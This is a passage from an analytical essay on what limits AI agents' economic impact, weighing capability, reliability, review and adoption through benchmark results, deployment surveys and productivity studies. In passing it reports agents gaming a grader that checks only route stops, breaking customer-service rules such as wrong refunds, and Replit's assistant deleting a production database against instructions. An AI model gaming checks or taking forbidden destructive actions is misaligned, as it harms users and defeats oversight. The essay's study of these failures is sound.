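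Inconsistency explains little of that result. Each model got one attempt per problem, but an attempt could last up to 72 hours and cost up to $300. The agent could write and discard as many proofs as that budget allowed, and only one had to pass the check. The agents failed mainly because they could not find a proof within the budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count includes any solutions found by humans or with larger budgets, so it is not a benchmark score. Still, a quarter of the problems were solved in about two months, without anyone making an agent more consistent at problems it could already solve.

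Results on long computer tasks are harder to interpret. Epoch AI counts an OSWorld 2.0 task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best completion rate, at 20.6%. By late November, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, led Snorkel AI's leaderboard at 44.33%.

The same leaderboard lists Opus 5 a second time, under the same settings, at 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference. The two runs may have covered different tasks, since neither score matches a whole number of tasks out of 108, while 43 out of 97 gives the first and 33 out of 105 gives the second. Steel.dev, which keeps its own table of results, warns that releases of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading. Its table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic reported that score itself, using modified tasks and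 grading. The best agents therefore complete roughly 30% to 45% of the tasks.

It is unclear how much of the rest is beyond them. In its better run, Opus 5 averaged 78% of the credit per task. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have completed only about 0.1% of tasks. It completed more than that, so its missed checkpoints must be concentrated in some of the tasks, as they would be for an agent like A. But they could also be concentrated because one early mistake can spoil many later checkpoints in a task that the agent could complete on another attempt. Snorkel AI also reports that completion falls almost to zero on the longest workflows, which could result from missing skills or compounding errors. Only repeated runs of the same tasks could distinguish these explanations.

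The leaderboard also offers a rough version of Cotra's experiment, because it lists Opus 5 at several effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of tasks it completed rose from 18.81% to 31.43% in one listing and from 22.32% to 44.33% in another. As Narayanan expected, more computation helped but did not make the agent reliable. But Opus 5 at its lowest effort did about as well as Opus 4.8 at its highest, which fits Cotra's view that a more skilled model removes failures. Extra reasoning is not the same as triple-checking every action, though, and the changes between releases also affect the comparison with Opus 4.8.

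Office projects seem to be further out of reach. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests agents on 91 tasks, such as producing spreadsheets and memos, from four multi-week projects with thousands of files. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on 31 of the tasks, no model scored even 50%. Bad luck on single attempts is unlikely to explain why every model did badly on the same third of the tasks.

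The 3% figure may be out of date. By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1811, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796. Elo ratings compare models with each other, so they do not measure how many tasks a model completes in full. Meeting every criterion is also a strict standard, since a professional's memo can miss one and still be useful.

Models also score low on other recent tests of office work. On MBABench 2.0, agents build financial models in spreadsheets. The top entry in Snorkel AI's November listing, GPT-6 Astra with the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored 15.8%. The same model scored 7.9% in ChatGPT, so even a very low score can partly reflect the software around the model. Benchmark designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so these results show that models fail at some office work, but not how much of the economy that work makes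 up.

### When one success is enough

If somebody can check answers cheaply, unreliability raises the price of a correct answer but does not prevent anyone from getting it. Suppose each attempt costs *c*, each check costs *v*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The average cost of a correct answer is

$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

If each attempt at a proof costs $300 and has a 2% chance of success, and checking is automatic and free, a proof costs $15,000 on average. Doubling the success rate would halve that cost. Raising it from zero to 2% would produce a proof that no number of attempts could have produced before, which is why people who care about discoveries put capability first. AI systems had already made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls those results "an existence proof" that AI can do such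 work. Results in some parts of AI research are also cheap to check.

The argument fails when checking is expensive. If a mathematician had to spend a week checking each attempt, at $3,000 a week, the same proof would cost $165,000. According to its *About FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI limits its benchmark of open problems to those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read every AI-generated proof.

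A check that is easy to run also has to test the right thing. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but an agent can pass with a driving route if the grading program looks only at the stops along the way. Similarly, code can be wrong and still pass tests that don't check the right thing. Even Lean guarantees only that a proof matches the formal statement, which may not match the problem the mathematician had in mind. Epoch AI's software translated 17 of the Erdős problems into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation. This kind of review has to be reliable, but it is needed only once per problem, not for every attempt at a solution.

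### The Princeton reply

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that reliability is redundant because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that this is true at the limit. A model with 100% accuracy is always consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always claims to be certain. They compare this model to a classifier that never makes mistakes, and so cannot make more of them about one group of people than another.

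They nevertheless call the argument "practically vacuous". Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so perfect accuracy stays out of reach. Without it, two models with the same accuracy can fail as differently as agents A and B do, and only A's developers can identify a fixed set of failing tasks to work on.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. At 80% accuracy, pass^10, the chance that all ten attempts at a task succeed, can be anything from 11% to 80%. Pass^10 also covers only repeated attempts under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent in undisturbed phone and office apps, but this did not predict how badly it would do once everyday hazards appeared. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much damage the remaining failures do.

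The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing, because a new test doesn't make existing work, such as paying invoices, any harder. If an agent's accuracy on invoices rises from 80% to 99.9%, it is nearly consistent at that job, even if the same model fails most tasks on the newest benchmark.

Cotra observed that once AI can solve a certain type of software problem, people use it for all problems of that type, leaving the ones it can't solve. This partly supports the reply. If people keep giving agents the hardest work they can almost do, the newest uses of AI will always be unreliable. But the older uses remain, and the amount of work AI does unattended depends on both.

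The reply also doesn't refute Cotra's main claim. Reliability and accuracy can need separate measurements and still improve for the same reason, such as models getting better at noticing their mistakes. This is possible even if two equally accurate models differ in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues report stronger evidence against her claim from their own tests, in which successive models became much more accurate but barely more reliable.

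## The case that the limit lies in checking, adoption and learning on the job

On both views so far, AI takes over more work as models improve, whether they gain skills or fail less often. People who hold a third view doubt that better models alone would change much. They point out that people can review only so much output, that firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, and that current systems don't learn on the job as employees do.

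A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's failure to learn on the job is a huge bottleneck, but he dismisses slow adoption as an excuse. Narayanan expects adoption to be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies.

### Learning on the job

Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) draws on more than a hundred hours he spent trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He asked language models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These short, self-contained, text-only jobs should suit a language model, but he rates the models five out of ten at them and still pays a person to do the transcripts.

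People have an advantage over models because they improve on the job. Patel's editors became very good by noticing many small things about his taste and his audience, whereas a model starts every session with the same abilities. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by stopping each student at her first mistake and giving notes on what went wrong to a new student who has never played, which wouldn't work however good the notes became.

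Models do learn within a session. If Patel rewrites a bad paragraph and tells the model why, its next suggestions improve, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Some tools carry a written summary forward, but the summary omits details. Claude Code has undone improvements it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for them.

A steady rate of improvement can outweigh a large head start. Suppose a model gets a task right 80% of the time and never improves, while a new employee starts at 50% and halves her failure rate every month. An employer who tested both on the first day would pick the model, but the employee would overtake it before the end of the second month and pass 99% by the end of the sixth.

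If capability means what a system can do at its best, then learning on the job is a capability, and Patel writes of "fundamental capabilities these models lack". Repeated attempts will not produce it, because every attempt starts from the same state. The usual measures, pass@k and pass^k, miss it because they treat the chance of success on a task as fixed, while learning changes that chance. A system that can't learn on the job can also look unreliable, as when an agent repeats a mistake in June that somebody corrected in May.

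Patel agrees with the capability camp that models lack a skill, but he doubts that companies can make up for it by training models on one office task after another. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had argued on Patel's podcast that they could. Bricken said data on white-collar tasks is easy enough to collect that he expected companies to automate those tasks within five years, even if AI progress stalled. Patel estimated that if progress did stall, under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

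Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, illustrates the disagreement with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objects that it isn't worth the cost of building one training programme for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, when a person learns both on the job.

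### Notes, memory and retraining

The most obvious workaround is to lengthen the model's context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. If six months of work fitted inside it, the model might not need to change at all. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes combining long context windows with good summaries and detailed documentation, though it describes part of this scheme as an untested sketch.

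In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a later essay, Patel objects that such a memory grows too fast. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for each fragment of text in its context, about 35 million times as much as it retains per fragment from training. An hour of video is about a million fragments, so at those rates a memory of six months of 40-hour weeks on video would need more than 300 terabytes. Text needs far less and newer designs compress the memory, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Patel also thinks people learn by compressing experience into a few useful lessons, which a perfect transcript doesn't do.

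The alternative is to change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but current methods need enormous amounts of data to do this. For example, the coding tool Cursor has a model that learns only which suggested edits users accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day, far more than any single employer produces.

Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, one copy of the model has the session in its context. A second copy, without that context, works on a real problem, and developers train it to make the same predictions as the first. Nobody has to score the work, and in principle the second copy keeps the lessons without memorising the transcript. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and pass what it learned to the underlying model.

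Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job as people do differ by years. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, and that December he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In a later essay, which mentions the leaked Claude Code source and so dates from March 2026 or afterwards, Patel still knew of no product that learned different things for different users.

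### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from its economic effects. Developers first invent methods that give models new capabilities, then turn those capabilities into products, which people and organisations adopt and spread through the economy. Rabanser and colleagues place reliability at the product stage, so on their account even a perfectly reliable agent would still face human, social and organisational obstacles.

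*AI's Reliability Gap* summarises a related idea from economics called the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on new procedures and skills, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Measured output per worker falls by 10%. If the new procedures then raise everyone's output by 20%, productivity ends up well above where it started, and anyone who judged the technology after the first year would have underestimated it.

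Computers seem to have followed this pattern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the large computing investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when accompanied by reorganised work, new skills and more decentralised decisions.

Patel calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope". He argues that firms hire people all the time, and that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once. An AI that worked like a person would be easier to integrate than a human hire, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. He concludes that firms hold back from using AI because the models can't do the work.

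His comparison assumes a system that adapts to the firm. Owners had to rearrange their factories around the electric motor, whereas a new employee can learn how an office runs by working in it. Today's agents are closer to the motor, since someone has to write down what they need to know. If they could learn on the job, they would take over part of the reorganising, and adoption would speed up. The skill Patel says is missing and the slow adoption Narayanan describes are therefore partly the same obstacle. But even if a model learned perfectly, its adoption would still have to wait for a regulator's approval or for a hospital to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

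Cotra accepts that AI could take a long time to replace every job, because the most cautious and heavily regulated sectors will move last. She worries more about where the first drastic effects will appear, which could be inside AI companies that use their own systems for research. Narayanan told her he would substantially change his views if those companies began letting AI systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money.

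### The six barriers

*Understanding AI Trajectories*, a 2025 report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines what stands between current systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can automate most mental work. It draws on a literature review, expert interviews and a workshop. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises the findings under six headings, although its text refers to eight limitations.

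| Barrier | Evidence given in 2025 | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Models do best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check | Checking or capability |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People keep an advantage on tasks of more than a few hours | Capability or reliability |
| Complex environments | Claude ran a vending machine and made no profit | Capability or reliability |
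| Reliability | Models are often confidently wrong, and small errors compound | Reliability |
| Adaptability | Models have no natural way to keep learning after release | Learning on the job |
| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled old ideas or pursued dull ones | Capability |

Adoption is missing from the list because AISI asked only about technical limits, though it adds that widespread automation may come well after the technology is ready. The interviews leaned towards experts who think larger language models will be enough to reach AGI, so the list gives less weight to people who think a new approach is needed. The last row is the most out of date, since AI systems made significant contributions to research mathematics within a year.

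### How far firms let agents run

Evidence from real deployments should help to choose between the positions. The most detailed comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, concentrating on 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, including 47% who said it ran for fewer than five.

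The teams kept runs short on purpose because, they said, the problems were complex, the agent might plan the same job differently each time, and longer runs took too much time. In 16 of the 20 interviews, developers had fixed the order of the main steps in advance. One agent prepares insurance approvals for doctors by looking up the patient's coverage, then reviewing medical necessity, then identifying risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Another investigates faults in live software but can only write reports, which engineers read before they change anything.

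These findings seem to support Pan and colleagues' view that reliability is the main bottleneck, but they also fit the other positions. The survey figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 38% who named "core technical performance" as their top priority were choosing a category that also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users. Errors grew more common as tasks became more complex, which could reflect missing skills. Teams also struggled to check results, since they may discover an insurance agent's mistakes only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

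The sample is also biased, because a job that agents can't do at all never becomes a deployed system. Builders of working agents will therefore report more trouble with unreliability than with lack of capability. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as fixed. The agents also ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

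The study also has some evidence on learning. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training. Interviewees said training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it when the model's version changed. This is roughly what Patel would predict, although two teams said the models already met their needs.

In December 2025 Anthropic used Claude to help survey about 81,000 people around the world, and unreliability was their most frequently cited worry about AI, according to *AI's Reliability Gap*. The category included false claims, fake citations, and checking that took so much effort that it defeated the purpose of using AI. It therefore combines problems predicted by the reliability camp with those predicted by people who stress checking. The result is weak evidence about capability, because people notice a wrong answer more readily than a use of AI that nobody has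 been able to offer them.

### When code outruns its reviewers

Programming is the best place to look for evidence that checking is the limit, because companies record who reviewed what. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the shared code. He and colleagues obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

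They succeeded in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

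Review changed much more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so these shares don't show how the counts changed. The number that got a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more careful work than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, to about the company's entire output in early 2025.

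If checking is the bottleneck, we would expect reviewers to be strained, as they were, but we would also expect that strain to hold back output, and it didn't. The company let AI do much of the reviewing and merged the code anyway. Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either human reviewers had been catching little that an automatic reviewer would miss, or the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues note that their measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, so their results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but can't show whether problems are building up.

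Other projects also merge code with little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects had received no review or comment from anyone but their author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. Review comments per line also fell over time on code with no trace of AI, so AI authorship alone can't explain the decline in review.

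### From code to software that people use

A merged change still isn't a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) linked the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to records of their AI use. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't and followed both over time. Commits, the small saved changes that make up a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with autonomous agents as well.

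The gains shrank at each later stage. The 180% rise in commits corresponded to 50% more projects and 30% more releases of finished software. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that production is only as fast as its slowest link, and that people are that link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value so far below one means that they mostly have to grow together. In the standard formula for output *Y*, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* carry equal weight,

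$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 A^{-3} + \tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If AI effort and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays fixed, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. These figures give the two equal weights for illustration. A larger weight on AI would raise the limit, but with this elasticity there is always a limit.

These results support the third position more than any of Pan and colleagues' findings do, but an estimate that human effort is the scarce input doesn't explain why the work still needs people. They might be fixing errors that a more reliable agent wouldn't make. They might be deciding what to build, which agents may do badly on every attempt. Or they might be waiting for a colleague's approval, in which case a better model wouldn't help. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear such bottlenecks as long as the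 process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, and Patel says models can't pick up institutional knowledge. The flat total for app use is harder to attribute to the model, because people have limited time for apps, although the new apps may also not be very good.

*AI's Reliability Gap* argues that these figures are evidence against the J-curve, because software developers have already done most of their adjusting and still see modest returns. A study by He and colleagues suggests that the adjusting may not be over. At their company, the estimated effect of adopting AI grew from about 50% after three months to almost 100% after nine, and code review was still changing when their records ended. A dip in productivity caused by reorganisation could easily last longer than that.

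### Why slow effects don't identify the cause

*AI's Reliability Gap* opens with the observation that AI has so far produced neither an obvious productivity boom nor mass unemployment among office workers, and goes on to argue that unreliability is a large part of the reason. The trouble is that all three positions predict slow effects. Let *E* be slow economic effects, *R* the claim that reliability is the bottleneck and *C* the claim that capability is. By Bayes' rule,

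$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid C)}$$

Suppose someone considers only these two explanations and thinks them equally likely. If slow effects have a 90% chance under *R* and an 80% chance under *C*, observing them raises the probability of *R* only from 50% to 53%. We would also expect slow effects if adoption were slow or if benchmarks overstated what models can do.

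Comparing occupations doesn't show whether checking or capability is the bottleneck either. AI has spread fastest in programming, where tests make work easy to check. Developers can also use those tests to train models, so programming is also where models have become most capable, and either advantage could explain the fast adoption. Similarly, if agents spread slowly in law, the cause might be that their work is hard to check or that companies had no easy way to train them for it.

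A comparison within one firm is better evidence, because it holds the tools and much else constant. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Patel would expect this gap, because long-lived code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which models may know better.

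Researchers with 28 months of detailed records couldn't tell whether developers sped up because the models improved or because the developers had learned to use them. They tested for a jump in output after each new model, but a fake release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, produced as large an effect as the real ones. A randomised trial could separate the two explanations. It would assign similar developers in one firm to one of two models that were equally accurate but differed in consistency, separately vary how much review the developers' work needed, and count finished releases instead of commits.

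## Has reliability risen more slowly than accuracy?

Company records can't show whether newer models have become more consistent, because the people and the jobs change along with the models. A laboratory test can keep both the same and give the same task to old and new models several times each. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models this way and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Much of the case for reliability as the bottleneck depends on that conclusion. Their data support part of it, but their overall reliability score combines several measures, one of which can fall when an agent gets better.

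### How the study worked

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their release dates ran from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). One test was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, limited to the 26 tasks that other researchers had found free of errors. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. A simple example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Software compares each answer with a stored one. People typically get more than 90% of the questions right.

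According to the study, each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, but the published τ-bench results for at least some models seem to come from only three runs per task. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, every accuracy and rule-following figure corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 78, the total for three runs per task, and none corresponds to a whole number out of 130, the total for five.

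The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Tools returned the same data in another format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Software made a fifth of all tool calls go wrong, mostly with timeouts and server errors. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked a log of the run for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a booking changed without permission.

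### How the scores are built

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency, the part closest to what pass^k measures, starts from the share of runs $\hat p_t$ in which the agent solved task *t*. The score is the average over all *T* tasks of

$$(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs, 0.36 if it solves it in four, and 0.04 if it solves it in three. Failures count in the same way, so a task that the agent never solves also scores 1.

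The full consistency score averages this number with two others. One compares the agent's actions across its successful runs, and the other measures how much its costs, running time and similar quantities varied.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with anything above 1 counted as 1. Predictability uses the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. If the agent states confidence *c* and the result *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

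$$\text{predictability} = 1-\text{average of }(c-y)^2$$

An agent that says 90% and succeeds loses only 0.01 on that task, but one that says 90% and fails loses 0.81.

Princeton University's *Methodology* defines overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total, so an agent that improved from 0.6 to a perfect score on it would gain about 0.04 overall. The average excludes safety so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. A reader who reviewed the preprint on PREreview objects to the equal weights, arguing that a bank should worry far more about wrong payments than about uneven running costs.

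### What improved and what didn't

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two tests. In late November 2026 it still had no model released after May. Three of the 15 models show the pattern. GPT-5.2 was run without extended reasoning in these tests.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
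| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Haiku was a cheap, fast model and the other two were flagships, so the table exaggerates how much any one class of model has improved. Still, it shows that the "small gains in reliability" are an average of very different changes. Predictability accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.15 rise, while robustness had little room to improve and consistency showed no net change.

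**Consistency.** The agents' methods varied as well as their outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. They read this as a weakness in planning. Some of the gap between the scores for mix and order comes from how the two are measured. If an agent searches, opens a page, searches again and opens another page on one run, but does both searches first on the next, the mix of actions matches perfectly but the order scores only 0.5. Order is the harder test for any agent, because runs with the same order always have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. The variation in resource use is easier to interpret. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 for steady use of resources on GAIA means that quantities such as cost and time typically varied by about half their average from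 one run to the next.

**Robustness.** Agents seem to cope very well with faults, but the tests may have exposed them to few. In *Benchmark*, Princeton University's page of GAIA results, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tool calls failed, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%. The nominal fault rate was 20%, but in the code printed with the study, the software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten remains after these retries, so if the tests followed this code, an agent would have met an error on about 2% of its calls.

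Rewording the task reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy, and the three models in the table scored 0.66, 0.73 and 0.91 in order of release. The researchers find it odd that a typo can do more harm than a server error, though the retries may explain some of that. Some rewordings made the task easier. One version of the Eiffel Tower question is directly about Paris, so the agent has one less step to do. Because the score is capped at 1, it can't show when a rewording has made the task easier.

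Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved in recent models, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for it. On τ-bench, however, most of the improvement seems to come simply from accuracy catching up with confidence that was already high. An agent that always claimed 90% confidence would get a Brier-based score of 0.35 at Haiku's accuracy, 0.67 at GPT-5.2's and 0.83 at GPT-5.5's, close to the actual scores of 0.38, 0.70 and 0.84. Gains in accuracy can therefore automatically raise predictability, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, even though Rabanser and colleagues say they designed their metrics to avoid this.

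GAIA gives better evidence that a model's confidence can reflect its accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right only 33% of the time there, and its calibration score of 0.81 means its average confidence was at most 52%.

Discrimination measures the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. It has changed unevenly across models. On τ-bench it rose from 0.41 for Haiku to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5, although the last figure is based on only 16 failed runs. On GAIA the same models scored 0.73, 0.80 and 0.76. The most accurate agent on GAIA, right 79% of the time, had the worst discrimination of all 15 at 0.57, so its confidence ratings would be almost no help in finding its wrong answers.

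Progress is clearest in safety. On τ-bench, Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. Progress since then has been uneven. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 broke rules in 12% of tasks. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The study describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a high one counts 1, so at least one of those five runs must have included a high-severity violation.

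The researchers also argue that tests like theirs could have given warning of real accidents, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions in July 2025. This claim is plausible but unproven, because they matched the accidents to metrics afterwards and did not test the products involved.

### How steady failure raises the score

The February preprint miscalculated outcome consistency. Its formula divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but the two variances used slightly different definitions. Whenever an agent's runs disagreed at all, the ratio exceeded 1, which made the score negative, and the software replaced it with 0. Four readers independently noticed the error. The authors switched to the formula given above and say the general trend still holds.

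The mistaken version gave the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome, and the 30% to 75% range in the February summary is best read that way. The corrected scores are higher because a task with four successes out of five now counts as 0.36 instead of 0.

Neither version distinguishes consistent success from consistent failure. An agent that always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60 has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. If a newer agent still solves the 40 every time and solves each of the other 60 half the time, accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but expected outcome consistency falls to 0.52.

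The fall would be larger if not for a quirk of small samples. At a true success rate of one half the formula should give 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes they all agree by luck. With *K* runs and true success rate *p*, the expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

which at *p* = 0.5 comes to 0.2 for five runs and 0.33 for three. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not quite comparable.

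Rabanser and colleagues count steady failure as consistent because an owner can learn to avoid the tasks that an agent always fails, as with Agent A. But the owner of the newer model in the example could also use it only for the 40 tasks it always solves, and would lose only some time finding out which ones they are.

The GAIA results show this effect. Haiku, which is right 13% of the time, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the agent that is right 79% of the time. The lowest scores are in between. The three agents with accuracy below 27% average 0.80, the four between 30% and 35% average about 0.64, the four between 46% and 63% about 0.71, and the four above 68% average 0.84. A model whose accuracy rose steadily through that range would appear to become less reliable and then more reliable. The study notes that some models are more consistent on harder questions, probably because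 they keep failing them.

### Counting repeated successes

Someone who has watched an agent do a job once mostly wants to know whether it will do it again. The published scores contain the answer. If *a* is accuracy and *C* is outcome consistency over *K* runs, a little algebra gives the chance of two successes in a row on the same task:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}2 = a-\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1-C}{4}$$

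Dividing pass^2 by *a* gives the chance that a task solved once is solved again. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, with three runs, pass^2 is 0.795 − 1.5 × 0.171 / 4, or 73%, and the chance of a repeat is 92%. The number of runs behind the GAIA figures is unclear, so the table gives a range for three to five runs.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
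| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 56% |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 87% |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 92% |
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 53–61% |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 53–60% |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 76–80% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, outcome consistency on GAIA barely changed, but the chance of repeating a success rose by at least 16 percentage points. All four agents with accuracy above 68% on GAIA repeat a success more than 90% of the time.

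That looks like good news for people who expect dependability to follow capability, but much of it is arithmetic. Even Agent B, whose chance of success is the same on every task and every attempt, repeats its successes more often as its accuracy rises. To take this out, we can ask where an agent sits between B and A:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{pass}^{\wedge}2-a^2}{a(1-a)}$$

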